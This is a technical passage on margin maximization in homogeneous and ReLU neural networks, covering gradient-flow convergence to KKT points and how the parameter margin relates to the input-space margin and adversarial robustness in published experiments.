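q − log n ≤ log(1/𝓛) ≤ q.

The smoothed margin is at most log n/‖θ‖^L below the parameter margin. With n = 60,000 examples, log n is about 11, and the gap shrinks to zero as the norm grows. For the logistic loss, the numerator of the smoothed margin is instead the score at which a single example would have loss 𝓛.

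### Why the smoothed margin never falls

The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the parameters grow. Here ρ = ‖θ‖, and θ′ = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) ∇qᵢ is the velocity of the parameters, with gradients taken with respect to θ.

Homogeneity enters through Euler's identity. Differentiating qᵢ(cθ) = c^L qᵢ(θ) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives ∇qᵢ·θ = L·qᵢ. Hence

θ·θ′ = L Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ L 𝓛 log(1/𝓛),

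because every score is at least the lowest one, which is at least log(1/𝓛). The right-hand side is positive once 𝓛 < 1, and gradient flow never raises 𝓛. From t₀ on, the norm therefore increases.

The velocity has a radial part along θ, of length θ·θ′/ρ, which changes only the norm. The remainder, u, is tangential: it is perpendicular to θ and changes only the direction. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖θ′‖², so by Pythagoras

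−d𝓛/dt = (θ·θ′)²/ρ² + ‖u‖².

Dividing by θ·θ′ turns the radial term into the growth rate of log ρ:

(−d𝓛/dt)/(θ·θ′) = d(log ρ)/dt + ‖u‖²/(θ·θ′).

On the left, replacing θ·θ′ by its lower bound L 𝓛 log(1/𝓛) can only make the fraction larger, and the new fraction is 1/L times the derivative of log log(1/𝓛). Multiplying by L and rearranging,

d/dt [log log(1/𝓛) − L log ρ] ≥ L‖u‖²/(θ·θ′) ≥ 0.

The bracketed expression is the logarithm of the smoothed margin, so the smoothed margin never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of θ changes.

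Lyu and Li also show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and that the norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). For L = 1, these are the rates Soudry and colleagues found for linear classifiers. The gap between the two margins shrinks only like 1/log t for every L. To reach a margin of about 0.001 on MNIST, Lyu and Li needed to raise the learning rate as the loss fell. With a constant learning rate, the margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data. The margin also rose in networks with biases in every layer, which the theorem does not cover.

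### The KKT conditions

A rising margin need not reach its maximum. The second half of the theorem describes where it stops, in terms of the max-margin problem, which is equivalent to maximizing the parameter margin. A parameter vector θ is a KKT point of that problem if every score is at least 1 and there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ), with λᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ > 1.

The monotonicity proof also explains why gradient flow approaches KKT points. When log ρ replaces time, the proof's last inequality shows that the logarithm of the smoothed margin grows at a rate of at least L times the squared speed at which the direction of θ changes. The margin is bounded above while log ρ grows without limit, so there are arbitrarily late moments when the direction barely changes. At those moments the velocity is nearly parallel to θ, which makes θ nearly a positive multiple of Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ)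 ∇qᵢ. Because the lowest scores dominate this sum, it has the form of the KKT condition. Lyu and Li prove that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖, meaning every direction to which the path keeps coming arbitrarily close, is the direction of a KKT point.

For the two-layer network f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), the condition can be written out neuron by neuron. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if it is inactive. If the input to the ReLU is exactly zero, sᵢⱼ may be any number from 0 to 1. Then

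wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ

bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ

vⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ).

Each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. Only examples with a score of exactly 1 contribute, and only to neurons that are active on them or exactly at the threshold. A neuron with a positive output weight adds the examples with label +1 and subtracts those with label −1. Multiplying the first equation by wⱼ and the second by bⱼ, adding them and comparing with the third gives ‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ² = vⱼ², so at a KKT point each neuron's squared norm is split equally between its incoming weights and bias and its output weight.

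The KKT point θ is also the Euclidean max-margin solution of a linear classifier whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(θ; xᵢ), held fixed at that point. But the gradients change when θ does, so a different θ may achieve a larger margin.

### Convergence in direction

Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction of the parameters has limit points but circles forever without converging. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for networks built from the usual components. Ji and Telgarsky were partly concerned about robustness, since a network's stability under attack might never settle if its prediction surface never stopped changing.

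Their theorem adds one assumption to Lyu and Li's: the network's output must be definable in an o-minimal structure, a class of functions that excludes endless oscillation. Linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers qualify. Under this assumption, the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The proof uses an increasing function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 such that, late in training, the distance the direction travels is at most a constant times the decrease in Ψ(a − smoothed margin), where a is the smoothed margin's limit. That quantity cannot fall below zero, so the total distance is finite and the direction converges. Each example's score divided by ‖θ‖^L then converges too.

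Ji and Telgarsky checked this on CIFAR-10 with a version of the convolutional network AlexNet without biases. The normalized scores of the training images levelled off. They also levelled off in DenseNet, which has biases and connections that skip layers and is outside the theorem. On two-dimensional data, the prediction surface of a network with 10,000 hidden neurons changed visibly between the time the network first classified every training point correctly and the end of training. Much of what determines the input margin can therefore happen after the training error reaches zero.

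A further theorem shows that θ and the negative gradient of the loss converge to the same direction if gradients are locally Lipschitz in the parameters, which excludes the ReLU but allows its square. Ji and Telgarsky use this to show that in two-layer networks with squared ReLUs, the final parameter margin is nearly the global maximum if the neurons' directions cover the whole sphere closely enough. In high dimension this takes an enormous number of neurons.

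### KKT points that are not optimal

For a linear classifier, every KKT point is a global optimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed how little of this survives in networks with ReLUs. Their simplest counterexample has two inputs, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both with label +1, and a network with two hidden neurons and no biases. Suppose that at initialization the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is inactive on both. The second neuron then receives no gradient and never changes. As the norm of the first grows, the second becomes negligible, and the direction converges to that of

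w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0.

Both scores are 1, and with λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 all the KKT conditions hold. The squared norm is 8, so the parameter margin is 1/8.

This point is not even a local optimum. For a small β > 0, changing w₁ to (β/4, 2 − β) keeps the score at x₁ at 1 and lowers the score at x₂ by β. The second neuron, pointing along x₂, can restore the score at x₂ with a squared norm of about 1.94β, whereas the change to the first neuron reduces the squared norm by about 4β. The best solution gives each input its own neuron. Its squared norm is 3.88, and its parameter margin is 0.26, about twice as large.

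The input margin differs even more. The network at the KKT point outputs four times the positive part of the second coordinate, so its output reaches zero at a Euclidean distance of 1/4 from each input. In the optimal network, the nearest point with zero output is the origin, at a distance of 1.03. Moving the two inputs closer to opposite directions makes the optimum better than the KKT point by an arbitrarily large factor. In this example, failing to maximize the parameter margin also reduces robustness.

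The bad initialization has a positive probability, as Vardi and colleagues point out, though not a large one: about 0.6% if the neurons' directions are uniformly random and either neuron may be the inactive one. Most of their other counterexamples assume a specific starting point. They also found conditions that guarantee more than a KKT point:

| Network | Limit of gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global optimum |
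| Two-layer linear without shared weights, if no hidden neuron ends with zero incoming weights | Global optimum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, if no hidden neuron's input is zero on any training example | Local optimum, not always global |
| Two-layer convolutional, under the same condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal with three or more layers, under the same condition | Possibly not even a local optimum |

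The second row does not cover the diagonal network in the five-dimensional example, because all but one of its hidden neurons had zero weights. Shifting a little weight to the strongest coordinate would have reduced the network's norm.

### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. Lyu and Li extended their results to gradient descent, but only for networks whose output is twice continuously differentiable in the parameters away from zero. This condition allows quadratic activations but excludes the ReLU. For smooth functions, a standard inequality guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss by an amount related to the squared gradient. No such inequality was available for functions with kinks.

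Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) closed much of this gap in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*. They study ReLU networks without biases, trained with a constant step size on all the data or on random batches. The effective step size for the direction θ/‖θ‖ is the nominal step size multiplied by a factor that goes to zero with the loss, so the discrete path increasingly resembles a continuous one. They conclude that the parameter margin converges to a positive limit and that the direction approaches the set of KKT points.

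Lyu and Li assume only that the loss is low enough at some moment, whereas Schechtman and Schreuder make the stronger assumption that the parameter margin stays above a positive constant from some point on. Without smoothness, a step could in principle undo a correct classification, and they do not prove that this never happens.

For one very small network there is now a complete proof. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier separates, and the three-parameter network

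f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g.

Because the output weights are fixed at 1, the network is homogeneous of order 1 even with its output bias g. Every perfect classifier satisfies |w| > |b|. Gradient descent that starts in this region either stays there or enters a region where both neurons are inactive on all three points and gets stuck. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions that rule out the second outcome, for example a constant step size of at most half the initial |w|. Under these conditions, which allow steps large enough to raise the loss temporarily, (|w|, b, g) converges in direction to (2, 0, −1), the global max-margin solution.

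The paper also gives the function that training produces. Up to terms that vanish with time, after t steps of size η it is

f(x) = (2|x| − 1) log(ηt) + (1 − |x|) log 3 for |x| ≤ 1.

In the limit, the decision boundary lies at |x| = 1/2, halfway between the classes, which maximizes the input margin. Convergence is slow. By the formula, the boundary is at |x| = 0.457 when ηt = 1,000 and at 0.479 when ηt = 1,000,000.

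### Networks that are not homogeneous

Output biases and connections that skip layers usually make a network non-homogeneous. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues recover much of the theory in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) by scaling different parameters at different rates. A network is quasi-homogeneous if there are rates λᵢ ≥ 0 (unrelated to the KKT multipliers) such that multiplying each parameter θᵢ by e^(αλᵢ) multiplies the output by e^α. In a homogeneous network of order L, all rates can be 1/L. In a two-layer ReLU network with an output bias, that bias has rate 1 and all other parameters have rate 1/2, so doubling the bias and multiplying everything else by √2 doubles the output.

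Their theorem again leads to a KKT point, but of a different problem. With the same constraints, this problem minimizes the squared norm of only the parameters with the highest rate, which outgrow the rest during training. This norm would include only the output bias for the two-layer network, and only the last layer's weights and bias for the image classifier ResNet-18.

Kunin and colleagues report from simple examples that this asymmetry can reduce robustness. The minimization problem can have this effect in a linear model with unequal depths. Let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂θ₃x₂, where θ₁ has rate 1 and θ₂ and θ₃ have rate 1/2, and let the inputs (10, 1) and (20, −1) both have label +1. Minimizing θ₁² alone gives a classifier with coefficients (1/15, 1/3) and an ℓ2 input margin of 2.9. The Euclidean max-margin classifier has coefficients proportional to (10, 1) and a margin of 10.0.

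This solves the problem, but training has not been proven to reach it. The theorem assumes that the suitably normalized parameters converge, and that every parameter vector that separates the data has a highest-rate part of at least a certain relative size. The linear model violates the second assumption because θ₂ can be arbitrarily large compared with θ₁ while θ₃ is zero.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Cai and co-workers proves that gradient descent with large step sizes also converges for smooth networks that are only nearly homogeneous.

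### Where the inputs enter

Lyu and Li's theorem and its proof do not use any distance between inputs. The proof treats the scores as n functions of θ and uses only their homogeneity and regularity, so it would hold even if no distance were defined between the xᵢ. The theorem therefore cannot by itself imply anything about the smallest input perturbation that changes a prediction.

The inputs matter through the architecture, which determines the score functions. In a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is

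∇ₓ f(θ; x) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ cᵢ(x) xᵢ, where cᵢ(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ² sᵢⱼ over the neurons j that are active at x.

Every example with a positive multiplier has a score of exactly 1. If the network is linear over a large enough region around such an example, the distance to the boundary is 1 divided by the dual norm of the score's gradient with respect to the input. The max-margin problem limits this gradient only indirectly, through the parameter norm. This limit gives a lower bound on the Euclidean distance to the boundary, which Lyu and Li cited when they tested whether longer training makes networks harder to attack.

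## From 2019: what a parameter margin guarantees, and whether longer training helps

Lyu and Li end the abstract of their paper on margin maximization by mentioning the "potential benefits of training longer" for robustness. They base this hope on an inequality that uses the parameter margin to give a lower bound on the input margin, but no upper bound. The lower bound depends on how steeply the network's output can change as the input moves.

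### From scores to distances

The Lipschitz constant K of a network, for a given input norm, is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. A perturbation of size r can lower an example's score by at most Kr. An example with score q therefore keeps its label at least until r reaches q/K, and

input margin ≥ minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / K.

For a linear classifier, K is the dual norm of w, and the two sides are equal.

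In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relationship to compute guarantees efficiently for large networks. With more than two classes, an example's score is the gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, gives the ℓ2 guarantee as this gap divided by √2·K, where K is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector. The √2 appears because a change of length ε in that vector can change the difference between two of its entries by up to √2·ε.

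Once K is known, the guarantee takes a single evaluation of the network. After ordinary training K is unknown, but it is at most the product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants. The ReLU has constant 1. A linear layer's constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and this factor is at most ‖Wₗ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a fully connected ReLU network with L layers and no biases,

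K ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

The squared layer norms add up to ‖θ‖². The product of L positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so the product of the squared norms is at most (‖θ‖²/L)^L. Hence K ≤ ‖θ‖^L / L^(L/2), and

ℓ2 input margin ≥ L^(L/2) · parameter margin.

The factor is 1 for a linear classifier, 2 for two layers and 16 for four. The larger factor does not make deeper networks more robust, because their parameter margin divides the score by a higher power of the norm. The inequality still holds with first-layer biases, since they add to ‖θ‖ without making the output steeper. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size r has ℓ2 size at most √d·r, so the guarantee for the ℓ∞ margin is smaller by a factor of √d. The ℓ1 margin is at least as large as the ℓ2 margin, so the same bound applies to it.

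### Why no inequality runs the other way

For the network f(x) = σ(x) − σ(−x), whose parameter margin on the examples at −1 and 1 is 1/4, the inequality guarantees an input margin of 1/2. The true input margin is 1. The guarantee is lower because the product of layer norms includes the slopes of both neurons, which are never active together. Adding the cancelling pair with weights of 3 lowers the guarantee to 1/20.

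Redundant neurons are not the only cause. Take the same two examples and

f(x) = σ(10x) − σ(10x − 1) − σ(−10x) + σ(−10x − 1).

This function rises from −1 to 1 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 and is flat outside that interval. All four neurons contribute to its shape. If each neuron's squared norm is split evenly between its incoming and outgoing weights, the parameter margin is 0.0125, which guarantees an input margin of at least 0.025. The steep section increases the parameter norm, but the input margin is still 1 because the output crosses zero halfway between the examples.

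An upper bound on the input margin would need f to be steep all the way from the example to the boundary. As Brau and colleagues put it, a binary classifier with K = 1 satisfies |f(x)| ≤ distance to the boundary, and the distance exceeds |f(x)| when f rises more slowly than its maximum slope allows. K is the maximum slope over the whole input space, so one steep region anywhere weakens the guarantee for every example.

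Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) bound the distance using the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, which Lyu and Li cite for the inequality. This local bound depends only on the Jacobian near the training examples, and they show that it is tighter than bounds based on the weights. But two networks with the same parameter margin can have very different Jacobians near those examples, so the parameter margin alone does not determine the local bound.

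When training raises the parameter margin, it raises the lower bound on the input margin. The input margin can still increase or decrease between that bound and its upper bound of D/2, where D is the distance between the closest examples with opposite labels.

### When a linear classifier can separate the data

The floor is useful if the largest possible parameter margin is not too small, and linearly separable data provide a case where one can check this. Let m be the largest ℓ2 input margin that any linear classifier through the origin achieves on the training set, and let u be the unit vector that achieves it, so that yᵢ u·xᵢ ≥ m for every example. The two-layer ReLU network

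f(x) = σ(u·x) − σ(−u·x) = u·x

computes this classifier. Its squared norm is 4 and its smallest score is m, so its parameter margin is m/4. A two-layer network with at least two hidden neurons that globally maximizes the parameter margin must do at least as well. Its ℓ2 input margin is therefore at least 2·m/4 = m/2, and its ℓ∞ input margin at least m/(2√d).

The argument extends to depth L by passing the two signals σ(u·x) and σ(−u·x) through the further layers, which gives a lower bound of m/2^(L/2) on the input margin. When the training set is just x and −x, m equals D/2, the largest possible input margin, so a two-layer network with the largest parameter margin has an input margin of at least half that.

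The proof compares the network with the linear one, and that comparison is only valid for a global maximum. Gradient flow guarantees a KKT point, whose parameter margin can be below m/4. Something weaker survives. At a KKT point of a two-layer network,

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and ‖wⱼ‖ ≤ |vⱼ|,

where λᵢ is the multiplier of example i and sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on it. Taking the inner product with u gives |vⱼ| ≥ |wⱼ·u| ≥ |vⱼ|·m·Σᵢ λᵢ sᵢⱼ, so for each non-zero neuron the multipliers of the examples that activate it add up to at most 1/m. Every example with a positive multiplier activates some neuron. If k neurons are non-zero, all the multipliers together therefore add up to at most k/m. By Euler's identity their sum is ½‖θ‖², so the parameter margin is at least m/(2k) and the input margin at least m/k. For two neurons this is as good as the result for global maxima, but in a network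 with thousands of neurons it guarantees very little.

Suppose the training set has 100 mutually orthogonal inputs of length 10, half with each label, so m = 1. A bias-free network with one neuron per example, each pointing along its own input, satisfies the KKT conditions because every other input lies on that neuron's threshold. Its parameter margin is 0.05, well below m/4 = 0.25, and the Lipschitz bound guarantees an input margin of only 0.1. The actual input margin is 1.4, so the network is not fragile even though the argument fails here.

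These data also show the limits of the guarantee for global maxima. The closest opposite examples are 14.1 apart, so the ceiling is 7.07, while m/2 is only 0.5. For n orthogonal inputs of equal length, m is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of √(n/2), because a linear classifier has to fit all the examples with a single direction. The inequality doesn't determine where a trained network's robustness falls between m/2 and the ceiling. In 2022, Vardi and colleagues proved that it can be far below the ceiling on nearly orthogonal data.

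Training can also produce the linear solution. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) lists three analyses in which two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero, converge to a linear classifier. All three assume linearly separable data, but their other assumptions differ. If the resulting boundary passes through the origin, the input margin is at most m, however far apart the classes are.

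### Lyu and Li's checkpoints on MNIST

Lyu and Li tested whether a rising parameter margin makes a network harder to attack. They measured the ℓ2 robustness of their homogeneous MNIST network at five points in the training run with the rising learning rate.

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Layer-wise parameter margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
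| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

Dividing by the fourth power of the total norm instead of the product of the layers' norms would make the values at least 16 times smaller. The network classified every training image correctly at all five checkpoints, so they all fall in the phase that the margin theorem describes.

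The parameter margin grew by a factor of 21. To measure robustness, Lyu and Li plotted the share of images that withstood an attack of size ε. On the training set, for ε below about 0.3, the five networks ranked in the order of their parameter margins. For larger ε, the first four kept that order. The fifth remained clearly better than the first, but in some ranges it had little or no advantage over the second, third and fourth. On the test set, the five curves were almost indistinguishable below ε = 0.2, and above that they showed the same pattern as on the training set.

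Longer training made this network more robust, but by much less than one would expect from the parameter margin. Going from 935 to 10,000 passes multiplied the parameter margin by 2.6 but added little further robustness at the larger perturbation sizes. The last stage is also far from ordinary practice. Lyu and Li had to rewrite the loss calculation to keep training, because a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² is too small for standard floating-point numbers.

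The Lipschitz bound explains very little of the measured robustness. In a convolutional layer, every pixel passes through the filter at several positions, so a k-by-k filter can stretch its input by up to k times the filter's norm. This network has one layer of 5-by-5 filters and one of 3-by-3 filters. Assuming the pooling windows do not overlap, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance at the last checkpoint is 1.18 × 10⁻³ / (5·3·√2), or about 0.00006. The perturbations in the experiment were thousands of times larger, so the bound could triple or halve without visibly affecting the measurements.

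Lyu and Li suggest that the margin and the robustness grew at different speeds because the Lipschitz constant near the data also changed during training, but they did not measure it. In one sense the explanation has to be true, because an example's score divided by its distance to the boundary is the average slope of the output between the two. If the normalized score rises 21-fold and the distance rises by a smaller factor, the normalized network must have become steeper there. It is still an open question why training makes it steeper. Lyu and Li propose combining longer training with methods that limit the Lipschitz constant.

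### Earlier in training, the boundary moves closer

Another experiment appears to contradict theirs. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance to the boundary from the first pass through the data onwards. They estimated it with DeepFool, an attack that makes a linear approximation of the network at the current point, steps to that approximation's boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The estimates are therefore upper bounds, as in Lyu and Li's experiment.

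For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, the average distance to the decision boundary over 1,000 images rose sharply in the first pass. It then fell over the rest of the 40 plotted passes, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and never returned to its early peak. The pattern was similar for training and test images. A fully connected network on MNIST showed a smaller decline. Mickisch and colleagues report the same for CIFAR-10, but their preprint, marked as work in progress, leaves those results to a later version. They conclude that longer training may reduce robustness. The decline cannot be due to the networks being too small, since the same architectures kept the boundary much further away when half of each training batch consisted of attacked images.

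The two experiments mostly cover different phases of training. Lyu and Li's first checkpoint came after 38 passes, when the network already fitted every training image with a loss of 10⁻¹⁰. The Fashion-MNIST network was still making errors after 40 passes. The margin theorem does not apply until the network has fitted the data, and before then the boundary must cross misclassified images to correct them. Mickisch and colleagues observed that misclassified images lie especially close to the boundary, and that an image that has just changed sides also starts out close to it, which lowers the average distance. This cannot fully explain the drop, because correctly classified images also moved closer overall. They also say that the trend continued when they trained for longer, but they report neither a parameter margin nor a loss close to Lyu and Li's. For ordinary training lengths, neither experiment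 supports the expectation that more training gives a larger input margin.

### Two neurons and two points

In a small enough network, one can follow both margins exactly. Smorodinsky and colleagues train the four parameters of

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂)

on the examples at −1 and 1, with the output weights fixed, so that the order is 1. The limit of training is as good as it could be. By working through the 121 possible combinations of activation patterns, Smorodinsky and colleagues show that all KKT points have the direction (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (½, ½, −½, ½). That network computes f(x) = x between the two examples, with the boundary at 0 and the largest possible input margin, 1. Gradient flow converges to this direction once the average exponential loss is below 0.5.

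How long it takes depends on the position of the boundary. After some time the first neuron is active only on the example at 1 and the second only on the example at −1. Each step of gradient descent then adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, and subtracts from w₂ what it adds to b₂. The quantities w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ therefore no longer change. Once both neurons are active around the boundary, it lies where their outputs are equal:

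x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The two scores are w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂. The example with the lower score has the larger gradient, so the scores approach each other, and therefore so do w₁ + w₂ and b₂ − b₁. These two quantities add up to a fixed total, w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂, so the numerator of x* tends to half that total. The denominator grows like ln t, so the boundary approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t unless the fixed total is zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate for gradient descent with any constant step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5. They describe it as the first explicit lower bound on how slowly the input margin of a non-linear network converges.

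With zero biases and starting weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, each neuron is active on only its own example from the start, and the equations of gradient flow have an exact solution. At time t the scores are ln(e³ + t) and ln(e + t), which gives these values:

| Time | Parameter margin | x* | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.679 | 0.114 | 0.886 |
| 50 | 0.847 | 0.140 | 0.860 |
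| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 10⁶ | 0.987 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| 10¹² | 0.997 | 0.034 | 0.966 |

The parameter margin rises towards its maximum of 1. The input margin starts at its maximum, because the boundary is at 0 without biases. It then drops, because the example at −1 has the lower score and its neuron's bias grows faster, which pushes the boundary towards the other example. The input margin recovers far more slowly than it drops. It reaches 0.99 only at about t = 4 × 10⁴², which is about 8 × 10⁴³ steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.05.

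The Lipschitz bound holds throughout. In this network K ≤ |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ √2·‖θ‖, so the guaranteed input margin is the parameter margin divided by √2. Between times 0 and 50, the guaranteed margin rises from 0.22 to 0.60, while the actual input margin falls from 1.00 to 0.86.

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a step size of 0.05 and standard He initialization, which draws each weight from a normal distribution (here with variance 2) and sets the biases to zero. In 2,368 trials the network learned to classify both points, which required w₁ to start positive and w₂ negative. In all of these, w₁ + w₂ came within 0.001 of b₂ − b₁, most within a few hundred thousand steps. From then on, the numerator of x* is nearly |w₁ + w₂|/2, where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. This numerator exceeds 1 in about 10% of the successful runs, so reaching an input margin of 0.99 in those runs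 would require a denominator of 100 or more.

Convergence to the optimum is "prohibitively slow", as Smorodinsky and colleagues write, but a typical successful run is robust well before reaching it. The distribution they derive for the numerator has a median of about 0.38. After 200,000 steps the denominator is around 10, so a typical successful run has its boundary about 0.04 from the centre and an input margin of 0.96. Their lower bound on the boundary's distance from the centre at finite times is also small. For starting weights in a certain range, it gives x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) from step 7/η onwards, where η is the step size. The bound never exceeds 0.024, and He initialization produces starting weights in the required range about 0.15% of the time.

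They argue, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same dynamics can arise in part of a large network. Larger steps, like those Lyu and Li used on MNIST, could speed up convergence. Scaling the step size by the loss is known to improve the rate for linear classifiers from 1/ln t to 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such steps can overshoot in a ReLU network and switch neurons off permanently.

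### Why the two margins are still confused

Vardi and colleagues presented networks that maximize one margin at the expense of the other. They expected this result to be surprising, because "our geometric intuition on linear predictors" makes maximizing one margin look the same as maximizing the other.

The difference is easy to miss because "margin" has several meanings in these papers. Sokolić and colleagues define the "classification margin" of a training example as the radius of the largest ball around it that lies within its class's region, which is a distance in input space. When Smorodinsky and colleagues write that gradient flow maximizes "the classification margin", they mean the parameter margin. The meaning can also change within a single paper. Lyu and Li define the margin of an example as its score, but they justify assuming that the network fits the data by pointing out that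 otherwise there is "no positive margin between the data and decision boundary", which refers to a distance. Brau and colleagues use the word both for the gap between the two highest outputs and for how far an input is from the boundary.

The inequality only sets a lower bound on the input margin, though it is easy to read as a proportionality. Lyu and Li state it correctly and conclude that "training longer can improve the robustness of the model on the training set". The word "can" matters, because raising the lower bound does not necessarily raise the input margin itself. Smorodinsky and colleagues omit this qualification when they summarize Lyu and Li's theorem, writing that margin maximization "inherently corresponds to pushing the network's decision boundary farther away from the training instances". Their analysis of He initialization shows that their own two-neuron network is a counterexample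 early in training.

More careful authors specify which space the margin is in. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* refers to "margin maximisation in parameter space", and Mickisch and colleagues refer to the margin in the input space. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that maximizing the gap between outputs, which ordinary losses increase, "does not necessarily increase the margin in the input space". It therefore adds a separate term for the input margin to the training loss.

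## 2018–2022: training for the input margin directly

Some researchers built the distance between the data and the decision boundary into the training procedure, rather than relying on ordinary training to increase it. They also called this maximizing the margin, but they meant the input margin. In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) distinguished it from margins measured in a network's outputs and warned that "the two are very different". They knew that gradient descent finds the max-margin classifier in the linear case, but thought this was of limited use for deep non-linear networks.

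### A first-order estimate of the distance

A training method needs a distance that it can compute quickly and differentiate. Elsayed and colleagues replace the network near x by its tangent, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇ₓf(x)·δ, and apply the formula for the distance to a hyperplane:

estimated distance = y·f(θ; x) / ‖∇ₓ f(θ; x)‖*.

The estimate is exact if the network is linear between x and the nearest point of the boundary. With more than two classes, f is the difference between the outputs of two classes. Huang and colleagues had derived the same formula in 2015 for adversarial training, as Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge.

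For two classes, their loss for each example is

max(0, γ − estimated distance),

where γ is the distance they want. A misclassified example has a negative score, so its loss is γ plus the distance to the boundary. Multiplying all the parameters of a homogeneous network by c multiplies both the score and the gradient by c^L, and the loss stays the same. Cross-entropy, the logistic loss for several classes, lacks this property. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of EMR* (2022) points out that once a network classifies an example correctly, training can drive the cross-entropy towards zero by enlarging the weights while the boundary remains close. Gradient flow also changes the direction of the weights, as Lyu and Li proved, but in a way that raises the parameter margin.

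The estimate can be badly wrong. The four-neuron network σ(10x) − σ(10x − 1) − σ(−10x) + σ(−10x − 1) is flat at x = 1, so its gradient there is zero and the estimated distance is infinite, although the boundary is at distance 1. Elsayed and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the denominator for numerical reasons, which would make the estimate a million. Training can therefore lower this loss by flattening the network around the training examples without moving the boundary. If the network is steep at x and flatter further on, the estimate is too small instead.

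Differentiating the estimate requires second derivatives, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant in each update and recompute it at the next step. On MNIST this made little difference to accuracy and saved a lot of memory. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

They also apply the loss to hidden layers, with the layer's output in place of x. Distances at a hidden layer depend on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes distances measured between the two layers ten times larger. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), which uses the estimate to predict how well networks do on new data, normalizes the distances for this reason.

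Elsayed and colleagues tested the margin loss, mixed with cross-entropy, against the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. The one-step attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the network's loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and perturbations computed on another network, the best margin model had 90% accuracy and the cross-entropy model 67%. On ImageNet, the margin loss raised accuracy under the one-step attack with ε = 0.1 from 33% to 44%. Models trained with the margin loss on all layers resisted attacks better than those trained with it on the input alone.

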